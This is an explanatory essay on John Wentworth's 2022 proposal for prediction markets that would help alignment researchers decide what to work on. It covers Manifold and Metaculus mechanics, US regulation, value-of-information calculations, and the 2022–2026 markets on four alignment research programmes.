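# John Wentworth's case for prediction markets that help alignment researchers decide what to work on

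## How prediction markets work, and what they asked about AI in 2022

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so a share's price can be read as the event's probability. People have run such markets on elections, sports and company sales, and more recently on the progress of artificial intelligence. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers disagree about which lines of work will succeed, and evidence that would settle the matter may take years to arrive. In October 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* on the forum LessWrong. He wanted markets that would help researchers like him decide what to work on, and complained that the existing ones covered little except when AI would reach given abilities. Whether such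 markets can work depends on who writes the questions and decides the answers, and on what a trader stands to gain by correcting a wrong price.

### Prices, payouts and liquidity

A typical share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a share costs $0.27 and a trader believes that the event has a 40% chance. The trader gains $0.73 with probability 0.40 and loses $0.27 with probability 0.60, so the expected profit on each share is

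0.40 × 0.73 − 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.13,

which is just the trader's probability minus the price. Buying pushes the price up and shrinks the profit on the next share. A trader with enough money and no doubts keeps buying until the price reaches $0.40. Someone who puts the chance at 15% would do the opposite and buy "no" shares at $0.73, for an expected profit of $0.12 each.

In the *Prediction Market FAQ*, Scott Alexander argues that prediction markets should generally be accurate. If a market were reliably worse than some known expert, a trader could get rich by betting on that expert's opinion, and those bets would correct the price. This only works when the profit is worth the trouble. Alexander's own counterexample is Futuur, a small cryptocurrency site where traders put only a 75% chance on humans failing to reach Mars by 2024. The market held about $100, and nobody corrected the price because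 doing so meant tying up the money for a year to make roughly $33.

Traders have even less reason to correct prices on research questions that take years to settle. Alexander assumes ordinary stocks return 5% a year, which compounds to about 22% over four years. A trader who sees a share at $0.80 and thinks the probability is 90% expects to make 12.5% by buying it. If the question takes four years to settle, that trader does better to leave the price wrong and buy an index fund.

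Specialised questions have a further difficulty, which is finding anyone to trade with. Liquidity is the capital available to trade against, and Manifold, a site that figures largely in what follows, supplies it by formula. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes the mechanism it adopted for yes-or-no questions in March 2022. The site keeps a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and every trade has to leave the quantity

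y^p × n^(1−p)

unchanged, where p is the probability that the question's creator chose at the start. When someone bets one unit of the site's currency on YES, the system creates one YES share and one NO share, puts the NO share in the pool, and hands over as many YES shares as the formula allows. The current probability is pn / (pn + (1−p)y).

In a market that opens at 27% with the standard pool of 100 mana (Manifold's currency, written M100), a trader who believes the probability is 40% can move the price to 40% for about M17, ignoring fees. The trader receives 52 shares, with an expected profit of M3.6. At Manifold's exchange rate for charitable donations, M100 to the dollar, the trade costs 17 cents for an expected profit of less than four cents. A pool ten times as large would multiply both figures by ten. The larger profit is the argument for subsidizing a market, where whoever adds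 liquidity will probably lose some of it, in effect paying informed people to trade. Because moving the price of a thin market costs so little, that price may reflect one person's passing opinion.

### Resolution and conditional markets

Resolution is the decision about how a question came out and who gets paid, made by a stated rule or a named person. On Manifold, the creator of a question resolves it as YES, NO, a percentage that splits the payout, or N/A, which reverses every trade.

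That refund makes conditional markets possible. Someone might create a market on the question "If a foundation funds this project, will the project produce a replicated result by the end of 2027?" If the foundation declines, the creator resolves the market N/A and everyone gets their stake back, so traders need only consider cases in which the foundation funds the project. A funder could compare prices across similar markets on rival projects to decide where the money should go, but the comparison can mislead, because whatever leads a foundation to fund a project may also affect how the project turns out.

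### Manifold and Metaculus

In 2022 the two most important sites for questions about AI ran on nearly opposite principles. Manifold let any user write a question about anything, including their personal life, bet on it, and later resolve it. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) says "Nothing" happens when a creator resolves a market wrongly. Traders had to judge creators by their records, although the company began that year to put a warning beside the names of those who drew many complaints.

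That freedom allowed for judgement markets, which resolve according to what a named person later thinks. A researcher could ask, "Will I consider this approach important in four years?" without having to define "important" any further.

Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started, does not consider itself a prediction market. Its users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. A question therefore needs no liquidity, and ten forecasters are enough for a usable median. However, a forecaster with unusually good information on one question cannot stake more on it, as a trader could.

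The larger difference is in the questions. Volunteer moderators review and edit what users submit, and only the site's administrators resolve public questions. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to leave little room for discretion, and warn that staff will normally reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Authors should also apply the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely that the event did or didn't happen. One example that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The question is close to alignment researchers' central worries, and Metaculus agrees that the answer would be great to know.

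These rules don't allow public judgement markets. The closest alternative is a private question, which its author may resolve, but at most 19 invited users can see it and it earns no points towards anyone's public score. A researcher in 2022 could therefore choose between a site that accepted vague questions on trust and one that required public questions to be precise enough for a stranger to resolve.

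### Play money and American law

Bets on Manifold use mana, the site's own play money. In 2022, new users received M1,000 free. They could buy more or turn their winnings into charitable donations, but they could not cash out. Manifold said it used play money because of gambling laws. It acknowledged that people place silly bets when nothing is at stake and that some of its markets had fewer than five participants. In a later version of its FAQ, the company replied that traders compete for prestige, and cited the record of play-money markets inside firms such as Google.

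In a small test, Alexander spent 200 mana on a market about whether Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen would face a felony charge, pushing it from 5% to 95%. Other users pushed it back within an hour. This is encouraging, but the price was obviously absurd. An error in a market on the prospects of a branch of abstract mathematics would be much harder to spot.

Real-money prediction markets were hard to run in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, had a 2011 rule against event contracts in five categories, including war and "gaming", but the rule defined none of them, according to the law firm Cahill. In *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (early 2022), Alexander called the regulatory hurdles "near-impossible". PredictIt, a political betting site, operated under an exemption that capped each bettor at $850 on a question. Alexander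 estimated that removing the site's slight conservative lean would have taken about $85,000. The CFTC withdrew the exemption in August 2022. Kalshi, a federally licensed exchange, already took dollar bets on matters such as the weather, so one reader of Wentworth's post somewhat overstated the restrictions in concluding that real-money markets were illegal on anything but finance and perhaps elections.

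The federal position has since reversed. Kalshi won a court case over election contracts in 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025 after the change of administration. In February 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the agency withdrew a 2024 proposal to specify which contracts were contrary to the public interest. In June it proposed a replacement that would generally permit sports contracts, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* reported. The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

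Many states still regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. By early November, federal appeals courts had split two to one on the question and three petitions were before the Supreme Court, as the law professor Steve Vladeck explains in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). By then, Utah had charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies.

None of this helps judgement markets much. Federal law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and a contract that pays according to one researcher's opinion is unlikely to meet that standard. Play money remains the practical choice for such questions.

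### Two earlier proposals

The idea of using betting to guide research predates these sites. In the 1990s Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed "idea futures", markets in which scientists would stake money as well as reputation on disputed scientific claims. The prices would show outsiders the consensus. A funder could also subsidise a market on a question without choosing who should study it or how, because whoever found the answer could profit by trading on it before it became public. The scheme needs claims that will eventually be clearly shown true or false, which excludes much of what a researcher wants to know when choosing a topic.

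Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, found a way round that restriction. In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018), he suggested that forecasters predict what a trusted evaluator will later conclude. In his example, a careful reviewer named Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10 but cannot read them all. Forecasters predict her score for each of 100 papers. Samantha then reviews ten, chosen at random, and everyone can use the forecasters' accuracy on those ten to judge how far to trust the other 90 predictions. Because she reviews only ten papers, she can spend 40 hours on each instead of four.

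Gooen preferred a site like Metaculus for this because he thought formal markets had too much overhead for thousands of small questions. He also expected that individuals who promise an evaluation several years ahead would often fail to deliver it, so he thought an organisation should back the promise.

### Four research programmes, and the questions of autumn 2022

Wentworth's proposal was close to Gooen's, and the evaluator could be the researcher at a later date. On 20 October 2022 the LessWrong user tailcalled announced in *AI research program prediction markets* that Manifold now had markets on four research programmes, each a line of work with shared assumptions and aims.

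Natural abstractions, Wentworth's own programme, starts from the hypothesis that very different minds learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". They would do so because these concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters far away from it. If the hypothesis is right, researchers might find human concepts inside a trained network and use them to specify what the system should aim at.

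Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a mathematical theory of learning for agents too small to hold an exact model of the world. It replaces the single probability distribution of ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. The aim is to prove guarantees about how such agents behave.

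Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022. They argue that training by reward strengthens many separate dispositions, or "shards", rather than making reward the system's goal, and that each shard is active in situations like those that formed it. Proponents of the theory want to know which experiences produce which values, so that developers can choose experiences that produce the values they want.

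Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's programme for the case where developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) on the same principles as the human brain. Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn during life from the innate circuits that steer them with drives and rewards. He asks what an artificial version of those circuits would need to contain for the system to be safe.

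Almost no questions on either site that autumn were relevant to these programmes. Most AI questions were about timelines, meaning when AI would reach some level of ability. Metaculus had a long-running one on when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Its writers had worked hard to operationalize the phrase, or give it a definite rule for resolution. One system had to pass a form of the Turing test, answer a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A companion question with stricter terms required, among other things, that the system assemble a model Ferrari from its instructions. On Manifold, traders could bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

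Wentworth did not count the AI questions on Manifold, but described them as "about a gazillion different flavors" of capabilities question, with a few about society's reaction. An exception was a Metaculus question about whether anyone would solve the control problem (roughly, how to keep a very capable AI under human direction) before weakly general AI arrived. But that question covered the whole field at once, so a forecast of 10% or 50% would have given a researcher no reason to prefer shard theory to infra-Bayesianism.

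## Wentworth's argument of October 2022 and the replies

Wentworth opens *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* with a list of questions that guide his own work, many of them about other people's research. He asks which recent papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, will turn out in a year or two to have been correct and valuable. He also asks whether infra-Bayesianism will ever help with real systems or whether its mathematics has become permanently disconnected from them. Predictive processing is a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and Wentworth wonders whether it has any mathematics behind it beyond a standard method for approximating difficult probability distributions. He mentions shard theory alongside it. Another question concerns HCH, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's scheme in which a person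 splits a hard question into easier ones and hands them to copies of themselves, who can split them again. Wentworth doubts that this helps when the person at the top can't already see how to split the problem.

Other questions concern Wentworth's own research programme, including what evidence for and against the natural abstraction hypothesis will appear over the next few years, whether anyone will prove a certain conjecture, and whether someone else will prove it if he doesn't work on it. The answer to the last question would largely determine whether he should work on the conjecture, since he gains little from spending a year on a proof that somebody else would have found anyway. Only a conditional market could address that question, but his reasons for leaving the conjecture alone might also affect other people's chances of proving it.

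He reduces the list to two general questions: what he, or someone whose judgement he finds informative, will later think he should have paid more attention to, and what he should have ignored or moved on from sooner.

With these in mind, Wentworth looked at the AI questions on Manifold and found the many versions of the timelines question described above. He saw some value in the variety. A single definition can fail to capture what it is meant to measure. For example, an AI might do most office work and still fail to explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. If several definitions give similar dates, a reader can be more confident that the answer isn't due to the wording of one question. But he did not think timelines were central to day-to-day research. He expected someone to object that timelines matter for some decision, such as whether to buy up companies that make graphics chips.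 He thought this came nowhere near justifying the share of effort that timelines received.

Wentworth advises anyone who wants to help to imagine being an alignment researcher, or a grantmaker who decides which researchers to fund. They should picture the day's work in concrete detail, such as probing a network's weights, making conjectures, reading papers or reviewing proposals, and then ask which predictions would have the most information value for that work. Anyone who arrives at yet another timelines question has probably made a mistake.

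One could also just ask researchers, but Wentworth warns, as product designers often do, that users do not actually know what they want or would like. That warning also applies to his own list, since he was a user saying what he wanted and had not shown that a price on any of these questions would have changed what he did.

### When a forecast is worth having

Wentworth gives no formula for information value, but decision theory has a standard one, and the following is a reconstruction of his argument in those terms:

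value of information = E[max over actions of expected value, given the signal] − max over actions of expected value.

The signal is the market price. In the first term, the researcher sees the price before picking the best action, and E averages the result over all possible prices. In the second term, the researcher has to choose without seeing the price.

Suppose the choice is between a safe project worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 if its approach works and nothing if it doesn't. The researcher gives the approach a 40% chance. The risky project is then worth 4 on average, so the safe one is better. Now add a market that is equally likely to say 0.7 or 0.1, and suppose the researcher trusts it. At 0.7 the risky project is worth 7 and the researcher switches to it. At 0.1 it is worth only 1, and the researcher stays with the safe project. The expected result is

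½ × 7 + ½ × 5 = 6,

which makes the market worth 1. The two possible prices average 0.4, as they must, because a researcher who expected the market to say something higher on average should already have raised the estimate.

The two projects break even at 0.5, so a market whose price could only be 0.45 or 0.35 would not help the researcher choose between them. Even an excellent market would not help if its subject doesn't affect the ranking. If a new forecast of AI progress makes both projects more valuable by the same amount, the researcher learns something true but keeps the same project. This is the core of the complaint about timelines.

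The formula also suggests that a market can be fairly crude and still be useful. If the right price is 0.70 and thin trading leaves it at 0.60, the researcher makes the same choice. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2021) similarly says of long-range forecasts that a plan is probably bad if it requires knowing some quantity to within 5% several decades ahead. Play-money markets with few traders might therefore be good enough for some research decisions, though not for close ones.

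The reconstruction assumes that the researcher knows what each project would be worth if it succeeded, which in practice is often the hardest part. It also assumes a fixed list of possible actions, whereas Wentworth hoped that prices would sometimes add to the list. In the comments he said he wanted to react to prices by thinking that he should read up on something because people were surprisingly optimistic about it, or that forecasters might be seeing a problem he had missed. In such cases a surprising price is useful because it prompts the researcher to find out why the traders disagree.

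### Common knowledge, and two better markets

A Manifold employee replied that the site was built partly to help with AI safety. The employee suggested that markets could make it common knowledge that AI was advancing rapidly, so that everyone would know it and know that others knew it too. People could then plan and might get some warning of bad outcomes. The employee conceded that this was roughly the timelines question again.

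Wentworth called the suggestion a hammer in search of a nail. He argued that most people neither trust prediction markets nor pay attention to them, so there are better ways to convince the public of anything. He acknowledged that LessWrong's readers gained something from seeing their views on timelines combined into one public number. But he said only people near that community would look at it, and he thought further markets on the subject had stopped adding much some time ago.

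Wentworth's claim about public attention has held up less well than the rest of his argument. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that markets have since influenced a few large political decisions, such as the Democrats' replacement of Joe Biden as their candidate in 2024. It suggests subsidizing the most important markets and says the public should know more about the capabilities and risks inside AI laboratories. The Biden example is weak evidence of influence, because traders and the party were reacting to the same debate performance, polls and calls for him to withdraw. The post also raises a problem specific to AI, which is that a trader who expects human extinction, or expects to lose all property, has little reason to hold a bet that pays out afterwards. Still, markets clearly reach more people than Wentworth assumed. That supports the employee's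 case for informing the public, but it doesn't help a researcher who already believes that AI is advancing quickly to choose between two projects.

Someone in the thread offered two existing markets and asked whether they were closer to what Wentworth had in mind. He said they were. One was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the alignment problem since the early 2000s, and Wentworth found it mildly relevant. If he believed the advance it covered would happen without his help, he might assume that other people would figure out interpretability, and he would concentrate on work that complemented theirs.

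The other market, by a user called Bionic, forecast spending on alignment. This could have been relevant in principle, but Wentworth already had a decent sense of how easy it was to get funding. He added that funding had changed his plans once, about 18 months earlier, when he realized how abundant it was for alignment research and decided to spend more of his time training people. A market's value depends on what its reader already knows. This information was valuable to Wentworth in early 2021 but nearly worthless by late 2022, because he had already acted on it.

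He said neither market currently made him reconsider how to divide his effort. He accepted that they might do so for someone else, but didn't think their creators had designed them for that purpose.

### Whether the bottleneck is questions or answers

Another commenter found the criticisms of Metaculus by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, pretty convincing, and asked whether the site could still be useful for alignment work. Wentworth said it could. He thought those criticisms, like most criticisms of prediction markets, were about the incentives and the people that produce the answers, while the main obstacle then was a lack of relevant questions. He said the quality of answers might become the bottleneck later.

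Metaculus's incentives drew several criticisms. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that the site's tournaments discouraged forecasters from sharing information, since doing so helped their rivals. The tournaments also rewarded exaggeration, because only the top few places earned money. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance may do better to enter 95%, because a bold forecast that comes true can win a prize, while finishing fortieth pays no less than finishing tenth. *Mantic Monday* reports that critics in 2021 also objected that the site's ordinary points rewarded people for taking part even when their forecasts were wrong. This favours someone who makes quick guesses on hundreds of questions over someone who studies one for a week.

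*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, from 2023, found that the site's forecasts were much less accurate on AI questions than on questions in general, which suggests that getting accurate answers was already a serious problem for AI. Those AI questions mostly had precise rules for resolution, and there is no obvious reason to expect better forecasts of whether a researcher will come to admire infra-Bayesianism.

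In the example of the two projects, suppose the market still gives 0.7 or 0.1, but its record is poor and the researcher moves only halfway from 0.4 towards the market's estimate. The researcher's estimate becomes 0.55 or 0.25, and the expected result is ½ × 5.5 + ½ × 5 = 5.25. The market is then worth 0.25 instead of 1, a loss of three quarters of its value. If the researcher moved less than a third of the way, the estimate would never pass 0.5 and the market would be worth nothing.

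Wentworth was right that better answers to irrelevant questions would not have helped him, and in October 2022 there were almost no relevant questions. But a relevant question is of little use until somebody can answer it reasonably well, so the quality of answers could become the bottleneck as soon as someone supplied relevant questions.

A member of Manifold's staff agreed that good questions were scarce, and added that a question usually conveys many bits of information about the world while its answer conveys very few. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but the number of bits is a poor guide to their value. In the example, an infallible yes or no before the researcher chose would raise the expected result from 5 to 7. The staff member also said that Manifold had made questions quick and almost free to create, which tended to produce ones with wide appeal, whereas really good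 questions often needed deep knowledge of a subject. Wentworth thought that Manifold had struck the right balance.

One commenter wanted Wentworth to be more forceful, and called it "insane" that alignment had no prediction markets with real money and high liquidity. The commenter wrote that LessWrong's community overlapped heavily with the forecasting community and included many "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Many others wanted to help but had no particular talent for technical research. The commenter argued that some of them could make a living by forecasting alignment questions, with a subsidy if necessary, and that researchers should routinely bet thousands of dollars. Someone replied that, given American law, the realistic options were to get the law changed, build a decent market on cryptocurrency, or take the legal risk, as Uber had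 in its early days.

Paying forecasters would mostly improve the answers, which Wentworth considered the lesser problem. Later events give his view some support. According to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions and Metaculus receives millions a year. The post argues that this much money should have produced concrete gains by now, and that it hasn't because people started with a method and then looked for uses. This is close to Wentworth's remark about the hammer, but he hoped that better questions would make the method useful, while the post argues for ending its funding.

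Someone still had to write the questions. Wentworth suggested that Manifold ask participants in MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, what came up when they were deciding what to work on. Another commenter proposed having a student search recent alignment papers for questions. A Metaculus representative offered to turn researchers' suggestions into usable questions.

The most elaborate attempt used pol.is, a website that Taiwan's government had used when drafting rules for ride-sharing. People submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups participants who vote alike and picks out statements that are popular across the groups. The commenter who set up the page had three kinds of people to please. Manifold's users wanted questions they could easily understand, forecasters wanted precise ones, and researchers wanted ones about their daily work. A question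 that all three liked would be useful, precise, and popular enough to attract the traders who make a price accurate. The commenter wasn't sure that, with only 10 to 100 people, the tool would work better than an ordinary forum.

A more basic doubt about seeking consensus is that the questions most useful to a researcher may be technical and dull to everybody else, so a vote across three groups would tend to discard them. Gooen's 2018 design avoids this by having an evaluator set the questions and an organisation pay forecasters to answer them, whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

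### Timelines and the choice of project

The weakest step in Wentworth's argument is his claim that timelines matter little for research decisions. His example of buying up chip companies made the opposing case look sillier than it is. Timelines can affect which project a researcher should choose, because some projects are useless if they finish too late.

Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the risky project is a theoretical programme that starts in 2023 and takes eight years. It will be worth 10 if it finishes before developers build AGI and nothing if it doesn't. The safe project, a one-year study of existing models, is worth 5 either way. The theoretical programme is then the better choice only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving after 2031, so the researcher can choose between the projects by checking whether the median date for AGI's arrival is later than 2031.

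Metaculus' forecasts fell on both sides of that line. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, which discusses whether short timelines should change the advice of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites forecasts of 2027 for weakly general AI and 2038 for the first general AI system. A researcher would need to know which of these dates marks the deadline. The deadline for a project may be the arrival of one particular ability, so the many operationalizations of AI progress are not redundant here.

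The order in which abilities arrive can matter as much as the dates. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* gives an example. If AI that helps people act wisely about the long term will come before AI that transforms the world in other ways, it makes sense to aim for a stable situation in which people can use that help, and to leave the hardest long-term questions until they have it. If the reverse order is likely, people should push now for the technologies that would help them understand those questions.

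Timelines also bear on what kind of system researchers should study. If AGI arrives within five years, its developers will probably have built it with methods much like today's. If it takes longer, a different design becomes more likely, such as the brain-like systems that Byrnes studies. Timelines also matter to anyone who trains new researchers, as Wentworth did, because the benefits take years to arrive. A timelines forecast is useful to everyone in the field, while a market on shard theory helps only the few people thinking of working on it. A good forecast might therefore be more useful in total, even if timelines were less important to each researcher.

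Part of Wentworth's position still holds. A researcher who has taken the existing forecasts into account will rarely change projects because of one more market with slightly different wording, just as Wentworth no longer needed forecasts of funding. Timelines also don't help a researcher choose between two programmes that would take equally long and apply to the same kind of system, because that choice depends on whether the ideas are good.

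There was also reason to doubt the dates. One participant in the careers discussion called the 11-year gap an inconsistency and said that others had pointed it out at least twice without the forecasters correcting it. The gap isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the later question had stricter terms. Another participant objected that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, least of all for an unprecedented event. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* says that forecasting its own examples properly would be closer to a research project than to a few hours' work. So timelines could greatly affect the choice of project, but more quick forecasts of the same kind would not have made them much more certain. The argument against giving timelines nearly all the effort is stronger than the suggestion that they hardly matter.

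### The request for judgement markets

Wentworth's advice was general, but in the comments he said he had hoped that a few readers would each write down questions such as "how will I rank the importance of X in 3 years?", commit to giving their own best answers when the time came, and set up a market on each question. This would also save him the effort. He thought the ideal person was someone fairly new who expected to do alignment research for the next few years, and that several such people would be better still.

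A newcomer has some advantages in this role. Someone who hasn't yet committed to a research programme can still change course when a price is surprising, and will learn a lot about the field before having to give a verdict. But traders have to predict the opinions of a person who has no track record and may leave the field. Other researchers can use the prices only if they expect to respect that person's eventual judgement.

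When tailcalled offered to make some markets of this kind, Wentworth suggested asking several narrower questions about each programme: how promising and how tractable it would seem, how useful it would have been to later work, and how widely its way of framing problems would have spread. He proposed asking lots of questions, covering parts of the alignment problem as well as whole programmes. He thought a market on one's own future judgement was especially well suited to anything that might be valuable but would take a lot of effort to look into.

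## The markets on research programmes, 2022 to 2026

tailcalled could follow only part of this advice. Manifold let each user open just five markets free of charge, and asking Wentworth's four narrower questions about every programme would have taken sixteen. Wentworth had also suggested a ranking by importance, but tailcalled replied under *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* that Manifold seemed to support only yes-or-no and open-ended questions. So on 20 October 2022 tailcalled opened one market for each of the four programmes, asking whether tailcalled would think by 20 October 2026 that the programme had "achieved something important".

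### The rule and the judge

tailcalled promised to evaluate each programme after four years and decide whether it had produced any important good results since the market opened. Unless the answer was "dead-obvious", tailcalled would probably ask a few respected alignment researchers for advice, and named Wentworth and Byrnes as examples. Both of them lead programmes on the list, so traders had to guess how much weight tailcalled would give to people with a stake in the answer.

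Each market's description was also to include tailcalled's initial opinion. In *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved...*, tailcalled wrote that the programme seemed to have slowed down or got stuck, with no real news for perhaps half a year. tailcalled had been excited about it at first, but had come to believe that developers would need to change the structure of networks before anyone could extract clean abstractions from them. This seemed to contradict the idea that the abstractions are natural, since any learning system is supposed to arrive at them.

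One reader asked how many important things tailcalled expected the whole field to achieve in four years, because every answer depended heavily on that number. tailcalled went through the lines of work within the four programmes, guessed the chance of a finding in each, and arrived at a total of 2.2 expected findings, with a warning not to trust the figure much. That is 0.55 per programme. If findings arrive independently and each programme has an equal share, the chance that a programme produces at least one is

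1 − e^(−0.55) ≈ 42%.

If the total were twice as high, the chance would be 67%. A trader could therefore profit by knowing how readily tailcalled would call a result "important", without knowing anything about shard theory. tailcalled offered to say whether particular past results would have counted, and gave some examples in the comments on the infra-Bayesianism market.

Another reader thought the results should have to be important for alignment, not just for science in general. tailcalled disagreed because a programme able to do something important for science was more likely to help with alignment too. Nobody was likely to solve alignment in four years, so any indicator would be imperfect. tailcalled's rule made the markets easier to resolve but less useful to Wentworth, who had wanted to know whether infra-Bayesianism would ever help with real systems. An important theorem with no such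 use could still resolve the market YES.

The trader Tassilo asked what would happen if Wentworth's work mainly showed that another approach was better. tailcalled said that pointing to a good new direction would count as an important achievement, but an unrelated change of direction might not. To tell the difference, tailcalled would probably ask the researcher whether the old programme had supplied any important insights.

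### Prices and outcomes

In September 2024 the natural abstractions market stood at 27%, with 29 traders. Manifold's *Markets by tailcalled* gives the prices for all four in June 2026:

| Programme | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | 22% | 20 |
| Shard theory | 14% | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | 13% | 31 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 10% | 22 |

Only two more people had traded on the natural abstractions market in 21 months. No record has been found of how tailcalled resolved any of the four markets after 20 October 2026, so the June prices are the last known. By June tailcalled had also opened a fifth market of the same kind, on belief state geometry, which studies how a network's internal activity represents its uncertainty about whatever produces its data. That market stood at 24% with 24 traders.

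The low numbers were not simply due to tailcalled being little known. The same user's market on whether the programming language Rust would adopt "yeet" as a keyword had 78 traders, and one on whether an "AI winter" would happen by 2030 had 127.

The verdicts would have been hard to reach. Turner got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material on shard theory, then moved on to experiments. An experiment on a network trained to solve mazes gave Turner evidence that real systems develop several shards for different situations. Wentworth's programme produced a theory of "natural latents", a mathematical account of the concepts that different minds should share. One reader who had followed the early work thought the theory was too simple to be much use, while another found it interesting but only a tiny part of understanding concepts. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes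 describes a sketch of how the brain's social instincts might work, published just before 2025, as huge progress after years of work.

The judge, tailcalled, also came to disagree with Bayesianism altogether, and opened a Manifold market called *Will I significantly deconvert Eliezer Yudkowsky from Bayesianism by the end of 2025?* In the comments, tailcalled argued with Kosoy that infra-Bayesianism seemed to need starting beliefs that were harder to compute than ordinary Bayesian ones. Kosoy didn't see where this idea came from. Someone who read the exchange could have bet against infra-Bayesianism because of the judge's views, without any opinion on the mathematics, and the low price may partly reflect that.

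No researcher is known to have changed plans because of one of these prices. Turner stopped writing about theory because readers said they already knew the ideas, because he found it hard to get intuitions across, and because he felt that more theory mattered less until experiments had confirmed the basics. Byrnes moved from neuroscience to the technical alignment problem in 2025 after sensing diminishing returns.

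The prices were also hard to act on. They gave the chance that a whole programme would produce at least one important result, but someone choosing where to work needs to know what one more person would add. A programme with a 22% chance and plenty of researchers may be a worse choice than one with a 10% chance and an obvious next step that nobody is working on. The prices also did not distinguish a programme that might produce one modest result from one that might solve most of the problem.

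Wentworth had hoped forecasters might notice problems he had missed, and they sometimes came closer to doing so in the comments. On the natural abstractions page, a user called weissz thought that some recent posts were redescribing renormalization, apparently without knowledge of the existing work. Physicists use renormalization to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. tailcalled replied that renormalization requires knowing the underlying mechanism, and that most natural abstractions don't. weissz suggested learning the small-scale behaviour from data instead, but tailcalled objected that natural abstractions are also supposed to appear in systems that learn only the large-scale behaviour. A change of a few percentage points in the market's probability could not have conveyed the possible problem weissz raised.

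### What a four-year bet pays

Someone added a subsidy to the natural abstractions market, but the subsidy attracted little trading. One user complained that nobody seemed to respond to the incentive, and was tempted to push the price to one extreme to see whether anyone was paying attention.

Low returns on long-term bets help to explain this. Suppose the price is 27% with four years to go, and a trader thinks the true chance is 15%. By that estimate, a NO share costs 0.73 and is worth 0.85 on average, an expected gain of 16%, or less than 4% a year. Staking the whole M1,000 that Manifold gave new users would bring an expected profit of about M164, or $1.64 at the site's rate for donations. If the trader could instead make 5% every three months on short questions, the same M1,000 would grow to about M2,180 over the four years.

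Waiting also makes the price less informative. If traders want at least the 5% a year that Alexander assumed for stocks, then at a price of 27% they will buy YES only if they put the chance above 33%, and NO only if they put it below 11%. If they want 10% a year, nobody will buy NO, because even a trader who is certain of that outcome makes only 8%.

Manifold's loans made it less costly to tie up mana in long bets. A critic of later changes to the site wrote that traders no longer received any compensation for waiting, and that high fees had made small pricing errors not worth correcting. Waiting is less of a problem near the resolution date, so the prices of June 2026 probably reflected traders' beliefs better than earlier prices did. But by then, a researcher who chose a programme in 2022 would have spent most of the four years on it.

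One trader offered to bet M15,000 on NO at 38%, or M50,000 at 50%, but wanted to talk to tailcalled first about how the programme was looking. This is sensible in a judgement market, because a trader may learn more about the answer from a short conversation with the judge than from a week of reading papers.

### Other markets on alignment research

Other users tried different rules. The busiest market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?*, attracted 163 traders. OpenAI had set up the project in 2023 to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. The market's creator required a breakthrough roughly as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had been for deep learning. One example was finding the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, showing how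 it develops in training, and editing the network to introduce specific errors.

The creator also specified that the market would resolve NO if the team dissolved or significantly reorganized first. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and the market resolved NO on 17 May. The price therefore reflected both the chance of a breakthrough and the chance that OpenAI would keep the team together, and the result was weak evidence of whether the research was promising.

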